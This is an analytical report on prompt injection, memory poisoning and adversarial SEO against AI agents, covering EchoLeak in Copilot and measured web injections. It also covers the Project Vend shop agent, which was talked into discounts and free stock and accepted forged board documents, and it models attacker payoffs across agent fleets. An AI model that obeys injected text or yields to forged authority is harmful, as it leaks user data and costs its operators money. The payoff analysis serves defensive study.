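In January 2025, the security company Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, by sending its user an email. The user didn't have to click on anything. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, put any data Copilot could access at risk, including stored documents and Teams conversations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the default settings left most organisations exposed, but doesn't give a number of users.

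Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, said there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer, and Microsoft said its customers were unaffected.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft took five months to repair the Copilot flaw. The company tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and had finished by 11 June, when Aim published its research. Gruss considered this very slow and said part of the delay came from getting the right teams at Microsoft involved and explaining an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them.

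Aim's researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. That would be a lot of work for an attacker to put into one victim, but not much for a product that many organisations use with the same settings. Gruss feared that other companies' agents had similar flaws, but an attacker would probably need to research each one separately, because EchoLeak had to get past protections specific to Copilot.

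### Promotions planted in memory

Microsoft (2026) described businesses that try to plant recommendations for themselves in the memory of a user's AI assistant. Its researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, in fields including finance and health. Free software had made the technique easy to copy.

When an assistant carries out an order in a business's text, the business has used an input-handling exploit. The result looks more like a preference exploit, because the assistant's later recommendations favour one seller and the user sees nothing unusual. Each success affects only one user's assistant, so the business has to get each copy to read its text.

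Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants stored the recommendations, or whether anyone bought anything because of them. Success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, but Microsoft gives no dates that would show how long the repairs took.

### Injections on live web pages

An injection on a web page can reach any agent that visits the page. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About one in 124,000 of the web addresses had an injection. 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections, so most of the people who placed them were reusing fixed strings.

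Many of the injections weren't meant to harm users. About 4,000 were written to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and roughly 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation.

The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The models followed the injection in about 1.6 percent of 5,200 runs. The rate was 4.2 percent for small models and between 0.6 and 1.2 percent for the other groups, and it also depended on the form in which the scaffold delivered the page. The table gives percentages of runs.

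| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| HTML code | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Full server response | 0.2 | 25.8 |

Most of the injections were invisible to human readers. HTML code contains clues that a passage is hidden, and conversion to plain text removes them. Some runs failed because the pages were too long for some models, but these failures explain little of the difference between plain text and HTML. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML only to 1.4 percent. Two owners with the same model could therefore face quite different risks from the same page, depending on whether the model receives it as HTML or plain text. However, the models were only summarizing pages, not doing tasks in which an agent could spend money or delete files.

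Nobody can fix these pages centrally. Site operators placed 81 percent of the injections in the main collection themselves, so they have little reason to remove them. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection then. That figure overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because a search on any one date is more likely to find long-lived injections than brief ones.

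Google's security researchers scanned monthly collections of two to three billion pages and found that malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, and few aimed to steal data. The team saw little sign of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a smaller set of injections with more serious aims, including financial fraud and destroying data. Both reports cover attempts and don't show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

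### Sellers who write for AI assistants

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested whether sellers could get search assistants already in public use to recommend their products. They invented a camera and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between it and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0 percent of the time when its page was ordinary and 59.4 percent of the time when the page contained a hidden injection. It recommended the real cameras 57.9 percent of the time. The researchers told Bing to search their own site, so the test did not measure whether Bing would otherwise have found the page.

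The camera test used an input-handling exploit to get the result that a preference exploit would. The researchers also tested plugins, which are add-on tools that a model chooses between. Mild praise for a plugin did not affect the model's choice, but wild exaggeration did, even without any instruction to choose that plugin. They warn that a good defence against prompt injection might not stop such claims. They reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024 and published after 90 days, while Microsoft was still building protections.

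False claims still worked on newer assistants. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes getting ChatGPT and Google to tell people that he was a champion hot-dog eater. The BBC also found companies using the same approach to bias answers about health and personal finance. In May, after the BBC publicised the problem, a search specialist used the approach to make Google tell people he was good at building sandcastles, according to *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026). These claims were lies, so they aren't clear cases of preference exploitation.

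Modern Retail (2025) reports that other sellers are rewriting their Amazon product listings to suit Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and that some have seen more traffic and sales. *As AI reshapes shopping, US retailers try to change how they're seen* quotes the head of a firm that charges about $3,000 a month to make brands more visible to language models. He said brands that used to publish three or four articles a month were now trying to publish 100 or 200.

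This shows that sellers think influencing assistants is worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of exploitation. Sales may have risen for other reasons, and a clearer listing can help the customer too. For example, if a seller states that a shampoo is fragrance-free, an assistant can find it for someone with a sensitive scalp.

### The shopkeeper in Project Vend

The best-documented case of people repeatedly talking a working agent into bad deals is a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic, which ran the trial with the testing company Andon Labs, reports that employees messaged the agent and persuaded it to give them numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish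 discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, but its resistance to those jailbreak attempts evidently didn't help it stick to its prices.

For the second phase, Anthropic used Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave the shopkeeper agent better tools and added another agent as its manager. According to *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half. But the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A second copy of a model is therefore a poor safeguard against a weakness in the first.

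The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic attributes much of this to a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The newer model may also have been harder to persuade, but the fall in discounts doesn't show by how much, because employees had grown tired of asking for them.

Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions. In an account reprinted by To Vima, the reporter Joanna Stern says her colleagues persuaded the Sonnet 3.7 version to give away nearly all its stock, which left it more than $1,000 in debt. The Sonnet 4.5 version, which also had a manager agent, refused price cuts for a while. Then a journalist produced forged board documents, and both the seller and its manager agreed to make everything free.

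So customers in two workplaces got free goods from the same model, and false claims of authority worked on both the old version and the new one. Each time, people adapted their arguments over many messages (one early success took more than 140), so this is evidence that a procedure carries over, not that a fixed string does. The forgeries also make this partly a case of deception. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use.

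### One repair for every copy

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak centrally, so its customers didn't have to do anything. When a provider runs all the copies itself, one change can remove a flaw from every copy on the same day, whereas flaws in ordinary software can survive for years on computers whose owners never install the update. Every copy stays exposed until the provider makes that change, and the length of that period limits how much an attacker can earn.

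A change to Copilot's scaffold does not protect an agent that another company has built on the same model. A change to the model's weights can protect more agents, but people who run their own copies of an open-weight model have to install it themselves. Neither change necessarily removes text already in a user's stored memory, and Microsoft advises people to review their assistants' memories and delete suspicious entries.

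New attacks also keep appearing. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

A developer could also retrain a model to ignore best-seller claims or to bargain harder, and every copy that received the update would change. But it's less clear who would ask for this. Aim could report EchoLeak to the Microsoft office that investigates vulnerabilities, and nobody disputed that Copilot shouldn't leak data. To correct a model's response to a best-seller badge, someone would first have to decide how much weight the badge deserves. Model updates can change such biases, as they did with the shopping agents' preference for certain positions, but not always for the better.

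A correction might also remove something customers like. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes made by its shopkeeper model came from training it to be helpful. Training it to bargain harder could make it a worse assistant in other jobs.

The closest thing to a shared fix may be a rule against sellers manipulating AI answers. Google's spam policies now cover such attempts in its search engine, and a site that breaks them can drop down the results or disappear from them. PPC Land reports that people had publicly documented companies promoting themselves in these answers by May 2025, a year before the policies explicitly mentioned AI answers. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

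Such a rule can protect everyone who uses Google's search, but it leaves the model unchanged, so the same page could still influence a copy that finds it through another search engine. The rule also wouldn't stop a seller from profiting from an agent's tendency to take the first offer it receives.

### What gets reported

EchoLeak received an official vulnerability number, an advisory from Microsoft and press coverage, although nobody is known to have lost anything. A customer whose agent pays 4 percent too much for a $40 kettle loses $1.60 and has no incident to report. If this happens to 10,000 customers, they lose $16,000 in total.

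The newsroom's shop lost much less than that, but it has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The entry's only source is The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Newspapers are unlikely to cover most cases in which an agent overpays by a dollar or two.

Searches of the web have a similar bias. Khodayari et al. and Google's researchers both began by searching for phrases typical of injections. This method misses injections with unusual wording, and it can't find preference exploits, because a claim that a product is a best-seller reads the same whether or not agents give it too much weight.

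Records of attacks can also overstate their scale. The AI-generated summary in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, puts the number of companies involved at more than 50. Microsoft had counted 31 companies and 50 attempts.

To detect a loss of a few percent, someone would have to compare many purchases with the alternatives on offer at the time. Shopping platforms have the records to do this, but they may earn money from the placements that cause the loss.

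## Calculating the payoff against a fleet

Few records exist of what attackers earn from either kind of exploit, but arithmetic can show what their earnings depend on. Security researchers had a similar debate twenty years ago, about the danger of most computers running the same software.

### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers dangerously alike. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because the next computer they reached was likely to run the same software. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on all of them. The paper therefore recommended using several kinds of system, as farmers plant more than one crop.

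In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the argument he had helped make. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. Second, diversity costs money, and one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two run by less skilled staff. Third, he thought two systems were little better than one, because the diversity that protects potatoes comes from hundreds of varieties. Dave Aucsmith had made a similar point about cost in *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange with Geer, noting that airlines standardise on a few types of aircraft even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet.

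*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run almost identical software on all its desktop computers. The workshop distinguished attacks that exploit mistakes in a computer's setup from attacks that exploit flaws in its software. Using a single, carefully built setup prevents many of the mistakes, but running identical software makes a flaw more damaging. The workshop recommended going ahead with the uniform setup and adding automated diversity, which randomly changes each computer's software in ways that break many exploits without affecting what the software does. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends the same combination.

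An agent's scaffold resembles the setup in this comparison, and its weights resemble the software. A well-tested scaffold can spare thousands of owners from making their own mistakes, but it doesn't remove a weakness in the weights. Automated diversity is easy to add against some cues. For example, a scaffold can shuffle products before the model sees them, so that no seller benefits from the top position. Shuffling doesn't help against a best-seller claim, which moves with the product.

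Hammond and colleagues apply the monoculture argument to AI agents. Only well-funded developers can build the leading models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar ones and share their security flaws. They suggest using a greater variety of models, among other remedies.

### Rehearsing on one copy

Suppose an attacker has an untested exploit with a 1 percent chance of working, and each of 10,000 copies is worth $10 to him if it works. If the copies all respond alike, he has a 1 percent chance of collecting $100,000 and a 99 percent chance of collecting nothing. If the exploit instead has an independent 1 percent chance of working on each copy, it will work on about 100 of them and he will collect about $1,000. His expected take is $1,000 in both cases, so identical responses alone don't earn him more on average.

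The attacker can rehearse by getting his own copy of the agent and trying one exploit after another until one works, which takes 100 tries on average if each has an independent 1 percent chance. He can then use that exploit on the whole fleet and collect up to $100,000. If the 10,000 agents were all different, he would learn nothing about the others from a success on one. He would need about 100 tries on each, or a million in total, and most would be on live targets where somebody might notice.

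He may collect much less than $100,000, because the customers' copies have different contexts and scaffolds from his. If differences protected the copies as well as they protected computers from the Storm worm, he would get at most about $1,000. If the exploit worked half the time, as many injections did when competition organisers reran them in unchanged conditions, he would get about $50,000.

### When an alarm closes the exploit

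An exploit also stops earning money once somebody notices it and fixes the problem. An encounter is one occasion on which an agent meets the exploit. Let *r* be the chance that the exploit succeeds in an encounter, *v* the attacker's gain from a success, and *d* the chance that an encounter raises an alarm that leads to a fix for every copy.

The first encounter always happens. The second happens only if the first raised no alarm, which has probability 1 − d, and the third only if neither of the first two did, which has probability (1 − d)². If the attacker could have up to *M* encounters, the expected number that happen is

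1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)^(M−1) = (1 − (1 − d)^M) / d

Each is worth r·v on average, so

expected take = r·v·(1 − (1 − d)^M) / d

While *M* is much smaller than 1/d, the take is close to r·v·M and grows with the fleet. As *M* increases further, (1 − d)^M shrinks towards zero and the take approaches its upper limit of r·v/d. With an alarm probability of 1 percent, the exploit lasts 100 encounters on average, so adding another million copies to a large fleet hardly changes the take.

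Failed attempts can trigger alarms too, for instance when a filter blocks an injection and records it. If only successes can trigger an alarm, each with probability *s*, then d = r·s and the ceiling is v/s. A more reliable exploit would then get the attacker to the ceiling sooner, but wouldn't increase it.

The ceiling exists only if one alarm protects every copy. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that instances of the same program watch for attacks and warn one another, so that defenders also benefit from having identical copies. Suppose 100 companies each run 100 copies, and each encounter with an injection earns the attacker $250 on average and has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm. If one alarm protects every company, the attacker can expect at most $25,000. If it protects only the company that raised it, he can expect about $15,800 from each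 company, or $1.58 million in total.

### An injection against a sales cue

These inputs allow a rough comparison of the two classes.

| Input | Injection | Sales cue |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate *r* | 0.5, close to measured repeat rates | 0.5, measured on GPT-4o |
| Value *v* | $500, assumed | $17, measured on GPT-4o |
| Alarm probability *d* | 1 in 100, assumed | 1 in 100,000, assumed |

The cue is the best-seller claim that Buecheler and colleagues found to be worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A seller who makes the claim can charge $17 more and still win half the choices, as he would at equal prices without it. He therefore gains an average of $8.50 per encounter. The injection earns $250 per encounter, about 29 times as much.

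Nobody seems to have measured either alarm probability. This calculation uses a probability a thousand times lower for the cue because a $17 overcharge is much harder to notice than a $500 theft.

| Possible encounters | Injection | Sales cue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15,800 | $850 |
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $8,500 |
| 3,000 | $25,000 | $25,100 |
| 10,000 | $25,000 | $80,900 |
| 100,000 | $25,000 | $537,000 |
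| 1,000,000 | $25,000 | $850,000 |

The injection earns more than the cue up to about 3,000 encounters, by which point it has almost certainly raised an alarm. The cue keeps earning and approaches its ceiling of $850,000 at a million encounters, 34 times what the injection earns.

The seller might do better still by not changing his price. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the claim, so he would win nearly all the sales instead of half. If he makes $40 on each pair, the extra sales would earn him about $20 per encounter, which his rival would lose at no cost to customers.

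Competition could reduce these gains. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which search assistants recommended every product less often as more sellers manipulated their pages. A thief who empties an account doesn't face this competition from rival sellers.

Other preference exploits may earn much less. A Dutch book that wins 0.2 percent of a $100 stake, like the average one against GPT-OSS-120B, earns 20 cents per encounter. Even if it were as unlikely to raise an alarm as the cue, it could earn at most $20,000.

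The difference in earnings comes largely from comparing a conspicuous theft with an unnoticed overcharge. An injection can also make an agent buy an overpriced product, which the owner may find as hard to spot as an overcharge from a sales cue. But the injected text is still on the page, where a filter or researcher could find it.

### Attacks faster than the alarm

The formula assumes that encounters happen one at a time and that the first alarm stops the rest. If 10,000 copies meet the exploit before anyone can react, alarms no longer limit the payoff. The injection then earns 10,000 × 0.5 × $500, or $2.5 million, and the cue earns $85,000.

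A slow repair has a similar effect. If another *L* encounters happen between the alarm and the repair, the injection can earn up to $250 × (100 + L) and the cue up to $8.50 × (100,000 + L). These limits are equal when *L* is about 3,400. If *L* is larger, the injection earns more in a fleet of any size. Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw in Copilot, and a widely used email assistant can read far more than 3,400 messages in that time.

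Some copies may never get the repair. In an earlier argument reported by IT World Canada, Microsoft's Scott Charney said a company using a single vendor's products could install security updates more easily, and Geer replied that some companies and individuals would always fail to update. With the inputs above, the injection would overtake the cue if about 3,400 copies in a fleet of a million, or 0.34 percent, stayed vulnerable and each encountered it once.

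An attacker can reach a whole fleet quickly much more easily with an injection. They can email 10,000 inboxes in minutes, while a seller has to wait for people who want headphones. An injection may also spread by itself if agents exchange messages. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single image spread a jailbreak through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, it would grow from one to a million in 20 steps.

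In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) recommend dividing a fleet into isolated segments to limit this kind of spread. If an owner split 10,000 copies into ten equal segments, an injection that entered through one agent could reach at most 1,000 copies and earn the attacker $250,000 instead of $2.5 million. But an attacker who could enter all ten segments would still reach the whole fleet, so Nagaraj and Lee want each segment to have its own credentials and supply chain. Segments offer little protection against an email that the attacker sends directly to every inbox.

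### What would reverse the ranking

With a million encounters and an immediate repair, the cue earns $850,000 and the injection $25,000. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the injection to earn at least as much as the cue.

| Input | Starting value | Value that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Injection's success rate | 50% | None |
| Injection's value | $500 | About $17,000 or more |
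| Injection's alarm probability | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 3,400 or lower |
| Cue's success rate | 50% | About 1.5% or lower |
| Cue's value | $17 | About 50 cents or less |
| Cue's alarm probability | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 2,900 or higher |

An injection that always worked would still earn only $50,000. A value of $17,000 is plausible if the agent can make bank transfers or read a company's confidential documents. The cue's value could also be low enough to reverse the ranking. Calling headphones popular was worth only 0.7 percent on GPT-4o. That is 91 cents on a $130 pair, which would earn about $45,500 over a million encounters, but only 28 cents on a $40 kettle, which would earn $14,000.

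The alarm probabilities are the weakest part of the comparison because both are guesses. The injection earns 29 times as much per encounter, so the cue yields more in a very large fleet only if its alarm probability is more than 29 times lower. The assumed ratio of 1,000 leaves some room for error, but smaller errors can also combine. For example, an injection worth $5,000 with an alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 would have a ceiling of $2.5 million.

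In a burst, the alarm probabilities don't matter, and the injection's payoff starts at 29 times the cue's. The cue would match it if the injection's success rate fell to 1.7 percent. The rate could fall that far, since one handwritten attack on coding assistants succeeded half the time in simulation but only 2 percent of the time on the real products. The cue would also match the injection if it were worth $500 per sale. At a price-equivalent of 12.9 percent, that would require a product costing about $3,900, but the products Buecheler and colleagues tested cost between about $50 and $300. Agents might be more careful with a larger purchase.

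### A fleet of two models

An owner could split the fleet between two models so that no single exploit works on all of it. Suppose half of the 10,000 copies run Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and half run the more vulnerable Qwen3 VL. Suppose also that an attack works half the time on the model where the attacker developed it. The transfer rates come from the replays by Dziemian and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of copies each attack would take over.

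| Where the attacker developed it | All Qwen3 VL | Half of each | All Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 44–81 | 47–66 | 50 |

An attack developed on Qwen3 VL does half as much damage to the mixed fleet as to a fleet that runs only that model. In a burst at $500 per success, the loss falls from $2.5 million to $1.25 million. An attack developed on Opus 4.5 would still cost the mixed fleet's owner about $2.4 million to $3.3 million. For an owner who already uses only Opus 4.5, adding Qwen3 VL offers little or no protection against attacks developed on Opus 4.5 and exposes half the fleet to many others.

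The zero rate is based on only 276 replayed attacks, so the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models, so some of Qwen3 VL's weaknesses may be unique to it.

A mixed fleet may also discourage attackers, because attacks on the resistant model are harder to find. But if each attempt costs $5 and one in 200 succeeds, as in the competition, finding a successful attack on Opus 4.5 costs about $1,000, far less than a payoff of $2 million.

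Even if no attack transferred, using two models would mainly change how the losses are distributed. Suppose each model has a 20 percent chance of being seriously exploited this year. With a single model, the owner has a 20 percent chance of losing the whole fleet. If the fleet is split evenly between two models that fail independently, the chance of losing everything falls to 4 percent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 36 percent. The expected loss is 20 percent of the fleet in both cases.

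The failures may not be independent either. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that models from different vendors can share blind spots because their training data overlaps. He considers one model that writes code and another that checks it. If *b* is the chance that the first makes a mistake in a given situation and *t* the chance that the second misses it, then

chance that both fail = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

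The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both models. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing how often both fail by how often both would fail if their failures were independent. The same ratio can describe two models in a fleet, and it was about 2 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in the TRAP benchmark. At that ratio, the owner's chance of losing the whole fleet would be 8 percent instead of 4.

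A mixed fleet can help against an overcharge because the seller has to post one price for everyone. Suppose half the agents run GPT-4o and half run Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the seller normally makes $40 on each $130 pair of headphones. Without the best-seller claim, he wins half the choices and makes $20 per encounter. If he adds the claim and charges $17 more, he still wins half the choices on GPT-4o but almost none on Sonnet, where the claim offsets only 1.8 percent of the price. His profit falls to about $14 per encounter, so he would do better with a smaller increase or none.

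### The cost of adapting to each target

The calculations so far leave out the attacker's costs. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that much of the cost of developing an exploit is the same however many people use the target. Attackers have therefore concentrated on widely used systems. Diversity makes them pay part of that cost again because they have to attack each variant of the software separately, as *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) points out.

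Suppose it costs $1,000 to adapt an exploit to a new model or scaffold. In the example, the thief using the injection recovers this after five encounters, and the seller using the cue recovers it after 118. A fleet with many small groups of different agents would therefore discourage the seller more than the thief. In practice, the cue may be much cheaper to adapt. At a cent each, the 1,152 queries used to price one claim on one model would cost about $12, which the seller would recover after two encounters.

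Adapting an attack can also make it last longer. Suppose 100 companies each run 100 copies with their own scaffold, and the attacker writes a separate injection for each company. An alarm about one text might not reveal the others, so he could earn up to $1.58 million, or $1.48 million after spending $1,000 per company. With a single text and a shared alarm, he would earn only $25,000. The cue would lose about $15,000 if adapting it also cost $1,000 per company, and earn about $84,000 if adapting it cost $12 per company. If each exploit used a single text, the cue would earn more than the injection at 10,000 encounters, but cheap adaptation can reverse that ranking.

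Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make customised attacks much cheaper, so that small and unusual systems become worth attacking. If the cost of adapting the injection fell from $1,000 to $10, attacking even a single agent with a unique scaffold would be profitable on average.

Attackers can also choose between a shared model and a smaller target elsewhere. Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the US Federal Reserve system, compare the two. In their model, an attacker who cares only about money prefers the shared model when the number of copies exceeds

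(extra cost of attacking the shared model + gain from the smaller target) / gain per copy

The extra cost includes the risk of punishment. If the extra cost is $500,000, the smaller target is worth $5,000 and each copy is worth $250 on average, the threshold is 2,020 copies. Better security for the shared model or a greater chance of punishment raises the threshold.

This result assumes that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the fleet, as it does in a burst. If copies are exposed to the exploit one at a time and the alarm probability is 1 percent, the gain can't exceed $25,000. An attack that costs $500,000 more than the alternative would never pay off, however many copies there were. Fast, shared alarms can therefore make a very large fleet unattractive to an attacker who wants money, though not to one who mainly wants to cause damage.

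When an attacker's gain grows with the fleet, larger fleets also attract more attacks. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the chance of a fleet-wide attack rises in proportion to the number of copies until an attack is certain. Before that point, doubling the fleet doubles both the chance of an attack and the damage it does, so the expected loss quadruples.

Better detection can also move attackers to methods it doesn't cover. Suppose an attacker divides his effort equally between two equally profitable methods, and the return on each grows with the square root of the effort. If a new filter halves the return on one method, he does best by putting 80 percent of his effort into the other. Total damage falls by 21 percent, but damage from the method the filter can't detect rises by 26 percent. A filter that catches hostile instructions but ignores sales claims could have this effect on a business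 willing to use both, but not on a thief who wants the contents of a mailbox and has no use for sales claims.
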